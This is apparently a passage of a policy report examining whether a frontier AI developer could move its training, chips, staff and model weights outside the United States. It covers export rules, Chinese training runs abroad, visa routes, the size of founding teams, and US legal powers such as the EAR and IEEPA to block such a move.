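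The planned location of the computing Anthropic has not yet received would also be useful evidence. At the end of June, the company had signed leases worth $321 billion that had not yet begun, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If the share located abroad grew after the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic might be preparing the option of leaving the United States, though it might also be following its customers or looking for electricity. A state fund's firm offer to pay for both the unfinished contracts and a new training run would be clearer evidence that a developer could afford to leave.

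## Finding chips for a training run abroad

A developer with money from a state fund would still need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to train at the frontier outside the United States. Most of the world's supply is in the United States or belongs to American companies, and American export rules apply to most of the rest, even in foreign data centres. A group that only wanted to train and publish one model that matched the frontier of a year or two ago would need far fewer chips, and could probably find them.

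### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. In an older count from May 2025, Epoch AI described the role of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

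Some of that 18% also belongs to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. These companies run data centres in many countries. Governments outside the United States have also backed projects, which accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. But companies seem to own most of these projects, Epoch AI notes, so a government that wanted to host a developer might have to buy out or persuade the owners.

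The largest sites are all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, come next. Each draws more power than the city of San Diego does on average.

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million of these in 2026. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million across all its data centres, but OpenAI uses many of them to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued and a host took two years to match today's largest site,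 the largest site by then would have about eleven times as much capacity.

Reaching an older standard, such as the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, takes far fewer chips. About 32,500 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days if they ran at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. Colossus 2 would have more than 40 times that capacity.

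### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 BIS brought in a rule to stop companies from getting round its chip controls by renting computing in third countries. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran.

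TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The limit is 12 million, so 758 H100s exceed it. For Nvidia's newer B300, the number is 223, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The limit of 758 H100s is tiny by frontier standards. Colossus 2, at its projected size, has about 1,850 times as much computing capacity. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a Chinese company can't train a large model abroad and stay under the limit. Splitting the work between networked sites doesn't help, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

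The rule covers any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in one of the listed countries, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. BIS also expects data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, so that companies can't avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The officials who wrote the rule had evidently considered moves that exist only on paper, a problem that Congress took two decades to deal with in the case of tax inversions.

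Chip sellers have to collect evidence of those checks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide it, BIS will presume the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. The control still applies after delivery, so a data centre in Norway that bought chips for European customers would need permission from BIS before giving a Chinese company access above the limit.

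### Losing the exclusion for American companies

Under the same rule, advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS thinks buyers in these countries are too likely to pass chips on to China. It decides applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with the United States.

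Under an exclusion for American companies, an exporter needs no licence if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports (National Law Review, 2026).

Judging by the rule's wording, a developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Zurich could lose this exclusion and need a licence to send chips to Malaysia. BIS wrote the rule to stop diversion to China, and there is no sign that it considered American developers moving abroad. It might well grant a Swiss company the licence.

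Losing the exclusion would matter more to a developer that bought its own chips or rented from a Malaysian company. If the developer rented from Microsoft in Malaysia instead, Microsoft might count as the recipient, and the exclusion would still apply. A developer that re-registered in Switzerland but kept its managers in California might also keep the exclusion, because the rule refers to where a company has its headquarters, not where it is incorporated.

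### Chinese training runs in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers have provided the best evidence that training runs can move. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had still been selling there. Since then, Chinese companies have steadily moved more of their training abroad, according to Techzine, citing the Financial Times. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

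Some Chinese companies gained access to chips abroad by leasing capacity in data centres run by non-Chinese operators. The chips never entered China, and the companies never bought them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

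A B200 has about 36,000 units of TPP, so the 15,000 in Tencent's deal have 540 million, or 45 times the new limit. This is equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in roughly three months. INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model, in Tan's view, but far too few to train a new one.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. Three-quarters of the data centres were in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). These figures are rough, because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including chips it uses remotely, at about 2.8 million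 H100-equivalents, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of ten.

DeepSeek could keep training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions, which suggests that the developers who went abroad did so because they needed chips. Their moves are therefore an imperfect guide to what American companies would do. American companies already have the better hardware that Chinese developers gained access to by training in Malaysia, and would usually have less to choose from abroad than at home.

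The November rule threatens these arrangements. Many of the leases run for five to seven years, but a data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. Otherwise, under the rule, it may "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips that are already in Johor, so its main leverage is the data centre's need for future shipments.

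BIS also says that a rule from 2023 already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main user of a foreign data centre. Many companies had believed otherwise. Tan wrote in May that such rentals were "perfectly legal", and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. If BIS is right, companies that relied on such rentals were breaking the rules for three years. A developer planning to move abroad could face the same risk, since officials might later read an existing rule more broadly than the developer's lawyers had.

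Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. Tan predicted that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage them to do so. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House of Representatives, would let BIS control both kinds of rental. Chinese companies can also buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even the low figure shows that the controls have failed to stop large-scale smuggling, though those chips went to many buyers over several years. A well-known American developer would find it much harder to gather that many in one place unnoticed.

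### Control of weights through the chips that made them

Even if a developer found enough chips abroad, American law might still restrict where it could send the finished weights, through the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. It already covers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, including chips made in Taiwan and built into a foreign company's server.

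The Diffusion Rule extended this reasoning from chips to weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule would have made the controlled weights subject to the EAR worldwide. Suppose a developer had left California for Paris and trained a closed model there on Nvidia chips, using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even though the weights would never have been in the United States, the developer could still have needed a BIS licence to send them from Paris to Abu Dhabi.

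The Diffusion Rule also limited how much computing could leave the United States. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, American companies that wanted the rule's broadest permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. Most countries outside that group would have had a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, which is enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but is a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity.

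CSIS points out that the exemption for published weights gave companies outside the allied countries a reason to publish their models. A US government worried about open weights could write a new rule without the exemption. A French company that posted a model trained on Nvidia chips would then break American law, even if no American had worked on the model. The United States could respond by trying to cut the company off from new chips.

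When BIS rescinded the control on weights, it also removed the accompanying foreign direct product rule, so a model trained abroad is now treated no more strictly than one trained at home. BIS kept the worldwide rule for chips and could revive its 2025 text for weights.

How customers use the chips still matters under the new rule, which counts computing that a company from an unrestricted country uses to train or supply models for a Chinese company. A developer that moved to France and sold its model in China could therefore bring its own data centre under the licence requirement. It is unclear whether posting open weights that Chinese companies could download would count as supplying those companies.

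Chinese chips would offer only a partial escape. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. In theory that is ample for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips risked violating the EAR.

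### Which countries could host a frontier run

No country outside the United States and China has close to the American supply of chips, but several could build a large site if the US government kept allowing chips to reach them. The table shows the US conditions on chip access in December 2026 for a developer with no ties to an embargoed country.

| Possible host | American condition for new chips | Main difficulty |
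|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, Canada and Japan | No licence for ordinary customers | Little capacity so far |
| United Arab Emirates | Favourable treatment under a July 2026 rule, and likely approval where a licence is still necessary | Dependence on American goodwill, and regional conflict |
| Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states | A licence, which BIS will normally grant | The same |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence decided case by case, unless the user has its headquarters in the United States | Suspicion of diversion to China |
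| China | A licence, which BIS will normally refuse | A shortage of Chinese chips |

The United Arab Emirates may be the strongest candidate. The Carnegie Endowment ranks it alongside the United States as the most competitive place for data centres, largely because big projects move fastest in those two countries. Carnegie estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so companies should be willing to pay double the American price for power if it lets them open a year sooner. A host country could therefore gain more from quick permits and grid connections than from low taxes. But war is a risk. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

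Malaysia's data-centre capacity has also grown quickly. In 2025, CSIS cited projections that it would rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with ByteDance leasing 628 megawatts. If the new rule drives Chinese tenants out, a relocating developer might take their place. It could probably rent chips already in Malaysia without a new licence, because the chips would not have to cross a border.

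All these hosts would need American permission, or at least tolerance, to get the next generation of chips. Washington can add countries to the list of five, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also consider import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports. These threats concern diversion to China, but a government angry at losing a leading developer could make similar ones. Tan warns that heavy demands may push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

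A developer that left against Washington's wishes might therefore have to rely on the chips its host already had, while the largest American sites kept growing. A company would struggle to keep up with OpenAI that way, but the chips would be more than enough for a group that wanted to train and publish one model. Tencent's deal suggests that such a group could rent them for around a billion dollars, which a wealthy state could easily afford.

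## Moving the staff

A state that rented enough chips for a large training run would still need people who knew how to use them. Researchers are easier to move than chips because American employees can generally leave the country without a licence, although China stopped some of Manus's staff from leaving China. The number who would go is less certain. A company that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to take most of its technical staff, whereas a group that wanted to publish one model might need only about twenty people.

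### Where leading researchers come from

The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute. It sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a rough guide to origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 59% of the 2019 sample worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022 the American share was 42% and the Chinese share 28%.

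According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), China produced 29% of top AI researchers in 2019 and 47% in 2022, and more of those it produced were working in China. This change did not require many people to leave the United States.

The foreign-born share of staff at American laboratories is less certain than people often suggest. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites MacroPolo for the claim that more than two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States trained abroad. This matches the 2019 data, in which 69% of top researchers at American institutions had a first degree from another country. But many of them then took doctorates in the United States, so "trained abroad" is a little misleading. The paper also says that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born,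 but this figure is hard to trace to any study.

The evidence is better for the people these laboratories recruit. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) followed 1,757 AI graduates of top American doctoral programmes and found that over half were immigrants, again judged by first degree. It also reports that all 11 of the leading scientists Meta hired for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants. It is therefore plausible that most staff at the frontier developers are foreign-born, but the companies don't publish the figure.

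Newer statistics under MacroPolo's name are unreliable. A website at the think tank's archived address now offers a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which says that 38% of top researchers took their first degree in China. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, says 47%.

### Why a foreign-born workforce counts both ways

Foreign-born researchers have already moved country once, and many could live and work in another one without a visa. Rules about foreign nationals also hurt them first, as happened to Anthropic's foreign staff under the June directive. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, until the industry objected. Although she could not take the model with her, a French researcher who lost access to her own project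 in San Francisco would have a good reason to take a job in Paris.

But immigration rules also give many of these researchers reasons to stay. An H-1B visa, the main temporary visa for specialised jobs, requires an American employer as sponsor. A worker who loses the job has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). People waiting for permanent residence usually need an employer to support the application, and permanent residents can lose their status if they live abroad for too long.

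If a developer moved to London, its H-1B workers could follow it or transfer to another American employer, usually without entering the visa lottery again. Rivals would be eager to hire them, so the developer could lose staff to its competitors.

Probably only a minority of staff are in this position. Rahman reports that Anthropic had 219 H-1B workers approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Other staff may hold student work permits, other visas, permanent residence or citizenship.

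### Visa barriers in each direction

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, mainly for workers outside the United States. The fee generally did not apply to students already in the country or people renewing their visas, according to Gulf News' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026).

Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 H-1B fee. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but a judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax. On 18 September, Trump extended it for another year. On 30 September, a judge in California blocked agencies from enforcing it until they followed the proper rule-making procedure (National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). The government appealed, but by late October the immigration service had begun approving petitions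 without the payment (Hindustan Times, *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*, 2026). The administration has separately proposed a $103,265 fee for petitions that go through the annual lottery.

The fee does not seem to have deterred the frontier developers. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H 1B* (2026) reports that Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 59 in the same quarter of fiscal 2026, when the fee was still in force. OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63 over the same period. A recruiter told the outlet that the fee was "a rounding error" compared with the cost of missing the right researcher.

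Restrictions on students could do more damage, because foreign AI workers usually enter the United States through doctoral programmes. The Economic Innovation Group found that nearly four in five new H-1B holders in AI had completed their education at American universities. In November 2026 a federal judge struck down a rule that would have admitted foreign students for at most four years at a time, less than many doctorates take.

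Other countries offer researchers simpler terms. The table gives the main routes as governments described them in 2025.

| Host | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Global Talent visa | No employer needed; up to five years at a time; a decision usually within three weeks for applicants abroad, after a separate endorsement |
| Canada | Global Talent Stream | An employer must apply; the government aims to process work permits in two weeks |
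| United Arab Emirates | Golden Visa | Ten years, renewable, with no employer as sponsor |
| Saudi Arabia | Special Talent residency | Up to five years, with no employer as sponsor |
| Singapore | Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass | Five years, not tied to one employer; most applicants need a salary of at least S$30,000 a month |

A well-paid AI researcher could probably qualify for most of these immigration routes, so admission is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Canada offered open work permits to 10,000 US H-1B visa holders in July 2023, and applicants filled every place within two days. Some may have wanted a permit only as insurance, so the speed of the applications doesn't show how many people moved.

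Some host countries with easy visas still don't have many researchers. BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* ranks the United Arab Emirates among the top three destinations for AI talent, but it counts a far broader group than frontier researchers. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* found fewer than 35 top-tier researchers in its Middle Eastern sample and reported that Singapore had lost 65% of its top-tier researchers since 2019.

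### How many have left

Sheehan and Zhuang provide the best test of whether leading researchers leave under pressure. They traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who worked at American institutions that year. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Over those years, the US government tightened student visas and prosecuted Chinese scientists in cases that often collapsed, and China's AI industry became much more attractive.

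These researchers faced suspicion and delays, but nobody banned their work, so a severe control might drive out more of them. Forty of the 87 were professors, who may have different reasons for staying than company staff do.

Unhappy researchers can change employers without leaving the country. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Changing employers can help a researcher who objects to how a company responds to a national control, but not one who objects to the control itself.

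BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) estimates that cross-border moves by AI specialists fell by 12% in 2025. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) cites data from the firm Zeki in which arrivals of top AI talent in the United States only matched departures. Both firms use broad categories, but together their figures suggest that the United States is attracting fewer newcomers, and they show little sign of a mass departure.

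### London and California

American developers expanded quickly in London in 2026. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic took space for 800 people, about four times its staff there, and that OpenAI opened its first permanent British office. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of the year, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025.

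Google meanwhile moved the leadership of its AI work the other way, to California. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, grew out of one group in London and another in California. Keeping researchers on two continents had slowed decisions and frustrated staff, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google's AI research and operations, moved to California in 2026, as did the head of an important coding project. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up daily management and stayed in London.

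Companies can evidently hire hundreds of people abroad while keeping the most important decisions in California. The London offices would make a later move easier, since a developer would already have managers, premises and trained staff there. But Google's experience suggests that a gradual move could leave a developer split between two continents for years while its rivals were not.

### Why experts gather in one place

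Economists usually attribute industry clusters to two advantages. A large local labour market lets companies find specialists quickly and lets specialists change jobs without moving house. People who work near each other also exchange ideas that nobody has written down.

Both advantages are strong in frontier AI. Developers publish few details of how they train their best models, so much of the knowledge spreads when people change jobs. California makes this easier by refusing to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such agreements in Britain to keep some departing staff from working for rivals for up to a year. A developer that moved to London could use similar agreements to keep its own researchers, but would wait longer for researchers it hired from other companies.

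In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the economist Enrico Moretti found that inventors produced about 0.7% more patents a year when the local cluster in their field was 10% larger. He also studied Rochester, New York, where the photography company Kodak declined after digital cameras arrived. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. An AI developer's researchers might therefore become less productive after leaving San Francisco, even if they all moved together. Patents are a poor measure of AI research, though, and staff who keep talking to former colleagues online may lose less.

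### What tax studies suggest

Taxes measurably affect where researchers move. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) used patent records from 1977 onwards to follow "superstar" inventors, the top 1% by quality. It found that a 1% increase in the share of extra income these inventors keep after tax raised the number of foreign ones in a country by about 1% and the number of domestic ones by 0.03%.

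If a country cuts its top tax rate from 50% to 45%, a top earner keeps 55 cents of each extra euro instead of 50, a rise of 10%. The estimates imply about 10% more foreign superstars, but only 0.3% more domestic ones.

Moving within the United States is easier than moving abroad. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) studied scientists with exceptionally many patents. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the ratio of scientists who moved there to those who stayed eventually rose by about 1.8%. Few scientists move in any year, so even a large percentage increase can mean a small number of people.

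The difference between foreign and domestic inventors probably carries over to AI, which suggests that a developer's foreign staff would be much more willing to leave than its American staff. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva also found that inventors respond less to a country's taxes when their employer does more of its research there, which is another reason to expect staff at a San Francisco headquarters to stay.

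The effect sizes in tax studies don't apply to controls on model weights, because a control doesn't change a researcher's salary unless it damages the employer's business. Some researchers might still leave because they believe in open publication, but tax studies can't be used to estimate how many.

### How small a founding group could be

Researchers who leave large laboratories have built competitive models with small teams. The table uses approximate figures from company announcements and press reports.

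| Laboratory | Founders | Money raised by then | Early competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco, 2021 | At least seven, from OpenAI | More than $700 million | Claude, after about two years |
| Mistral, Paris, 2023 | Three, from Meta and Google DeepMind | About €105 million | Mixtral, after about eight months |
| xAI, California, 2023 | Twelve, including Elon Musk and researchers from several laboratories | About $135 million | Grok-1, after about eight months |
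| Moonshot, Beijing, 2023 | Three, led by Yang Zhilin, who had studied in Pittsburgh | More than $1 billion | Kimi K2, after just over two years |

Mistral is the closest example of a group that might defeat a ban on open weights. It had about 20 employees when it published Mixtral's weights in December 2023. The model roughly matched GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Mistral's founders did not have to emigrate, because they already worked in the Paris offices of American companies.

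The London expansion could have the same effect. It puts hundreds of people with frontier experience in Britain, where they could resign and start a company under British law. American limits on the work of US citizens abroad would not cover the Britons among them. David Silver, a leading DeepMind researcher, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to The Straits Times. That would pay for most of a chip rental the size of Tencent's.

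A company that persuaded only 13% of its researchers to move, the departure rate that Sheehan and Zhuang found, would lose its place at the frontier. But at a laboratory with 500 researchers, the same rate would mean 65 people leaving the country over six years, about three times Mistral's staff when it released Mixtral. They would probably scatter among several countries and employers, and most would not want to publish a restricted model, but a founder would need to recruit only a third of them to match Mistral's staff.

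The four laboratories are a sample biased towards success, because founders who failed to build a competitive model attract less attention. Most of the four also started when matching the previous year's best model cost far less than it does now, so a new group would need more money than Mistral had.

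## Legal powers to stop a developer leaving the United States and its allies

No American statute forbids a company from moving abroad. To stop a frontier developer from leaving, the government would have to control what the company needed to take with it, mainly its weights, chips and money. Redwood Research argues that the president could do this without Congress, which is probably right for a whole company. The transfer of a single file of weights would be harder to block legally than Redwood Research suggests, because one of the two statutes it relies on exempts informational materials.

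| Power | What it reaches | Who must act | How fast | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list under the EAR | Weights going abroad or to foreign nationals at home | BIS | As soon as BIS publishes a rule | The rule exceeds the statute or restricts speech |
| Licence letter | The same, for one named company | Commerce Department | Hours | The same, or retaliation |
| EAR section 744.6 | Americans' work on certain foreign projects | BIS | Hours, by letter | The project is not of a listed kind |
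| IEEPA | Money and property with a foreign interest | The president | About a day | The exemption for informational materials |
| Invention secrecy order | An invention in a patent application | Patent office, for a defence agency | Months | Disclosure would do no harm |
| Defense Production Act | Government orders and foreign takeovers | The president | Days for an order, months for a takeover | No link to national defence, or an unfair procedure |

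### The control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could put weights back on the Commerce Control List, which covers items that need an export licence for some or all destinations. A developer would then need permission to send closed weights to its own foreign subsidiary, and BIS could refuse. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls on AI, because they are the technology itself.

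The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, generally lets BIS make rules without first consulting the public. BIS can also place items in a temporary category, 0Y521, for a year at a time while it works out permanent wording. In January 2020 it did this for AI software that analyses geographical images. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests BIS could do the same for frontier models. The 2020 control covered every destination except Canada, so a similar control on frontier models would have to include Canada to stop a move to Toronto.

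A developer would struggle to get a court to undo a listing. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts decisions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the general law under which courts review agencies, so a developer could mainly claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) expects courts to uphold export decisions, although she thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective. If BIS also removed the exclusion for published material, as the government did for encryption in 1996, it would face the argument that weights are speech.

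The State Department could go further and put dangerous weights on the US Munitions List, which covered most encryption until 1996. Courts cannot review a decision to list an item. Americans would also need approval to help foreigners develop a listed item, even if the Americans worked abroad. But listing the weights would disrupt the developer, because its foreign staff would need approval too.

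### Letters to a named company

The June directive to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw the model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

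Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce had often used these letters to restrict chip exports to particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

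Lawyers mostly criticised the government's claim that using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this claim "a considerable stretch". A developer that copied its weights to Toronto could not raise this objection, because it would be sending the weights themselves abroad.

The developer could still dispute the reasons for the order. Section 744.22 does not cover Canada, so Commerce would have to show a risk that the weights would pass from there to, for example, Chinese military intelligence. Congress also required the government to identify emerging technologies through a process that includes public comment, and a judge might ask whether it had done this for frontier models.

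A developer could also allege retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully in California over one of its supply-chain designations. The developer's lawyers would probably quote Michael, who said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

Officials can also lift a licence requirement in exchange for promises. The 26 June letter that partly lifted the controls recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials might approve a departing developer's export only if it kept its main data centres at home.

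### Americans working for foreign laboratories

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what "US persons" do, even when they export nothing. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. US persons need a licence to support certain foreign activities, including work on weapons of mass destruction, military-intelligence work in listed countries, and advanced chipmaking in China.

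BIS added the chipmaking limits in October 2022. Within days ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The government can therefore make Americans abroad stop working for a whole industry, at least if they want to keep their citizenship and be able to return home.

This rule would be difficult to extend to a commercial laboratory in London. ECRA lets BIS restrict Americans' work only for specified foreign activities, which concern weapons and foreign military, security and intelligence services. In May 2025 BIS warned that Americans might need a licence to help train models for Chinese companies, but only if they knew the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS might be able to restrict Americans' work for a developer that financed its move by working for its host's armed forces, but it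 would first have to extend the regulation to that country.

### IEEPA and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block financial transactions, which export law mostly does not. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and could then stop a developer from paying a foreign landlord, selling shares to a Gulf state fund or moving cash to a Canadian subsidiary.

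Redwood Research says the president could also use IEEPA to block the movement of model weights. But since 1988 Congress has denied him the power to regulate, even indirectly, the export of information or informational materials. This exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, covers publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds, among other things, regardless of format. A developer could argue that weights are information in a numerical format.

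The government could reasonably argue that people read, watch or listen to the items on the list, whereas a computer runs weights. The Treasury's sanctions rules also deny the exemption to software that is subject to the EAR, as closed weights are. Congress excluded items controlled under certain sections of the 1979 export statute from the exemption, but it repealed those sections in 2018, so a court would have to decide whether the exclusion carries over to items controlled under ECRA.

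The exemption is therefore most useful to a developer whose weights are already public. The Treasury also limits it to finished works, so a contract to train a new model for a foreign partner probably would not qualify.

### The TikTok and WeChat cases

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, and the Commerce Department ordered American companies to stop distributing and supporting them. A federal judge in Washington blocked the first part of the TikTok ban that September, hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not videos, but the judge held that TikTok's users exchanged informational materials and that the ban would at least indirectly regulate that exchange. A judge in Pennsylvania agreed in October, in a case brought by three people who made TikTok videos. WeChat users won in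 California on First Amendment grounds.

These rulings would help a company that sells access to a chatbot more than one that wants to export weights, because the judges protected the users' videos, not TikTok's source code or recommendation algorithm. A chatbot's answers resemble the videos, and the weights are closer to the algorithm. The rulings were also preliminary, and the appeals ended without a decision after President Biden revoked the orders in 2021.

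Congress later avoided the exemption by passing a separate law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. Congress could pass a similar law to stop an AI developer from leaving, but the TikTok law came almost four years after the first attempt at a ban.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, and the majority held that this word does not include a power to tax. Redwood Research thinks the ruling has little bearing on using IEEPA to stop a developer leaving, because tariffs are taxes and a ban is an absolute restriction. The statute's text seems to support this view, since it expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions.

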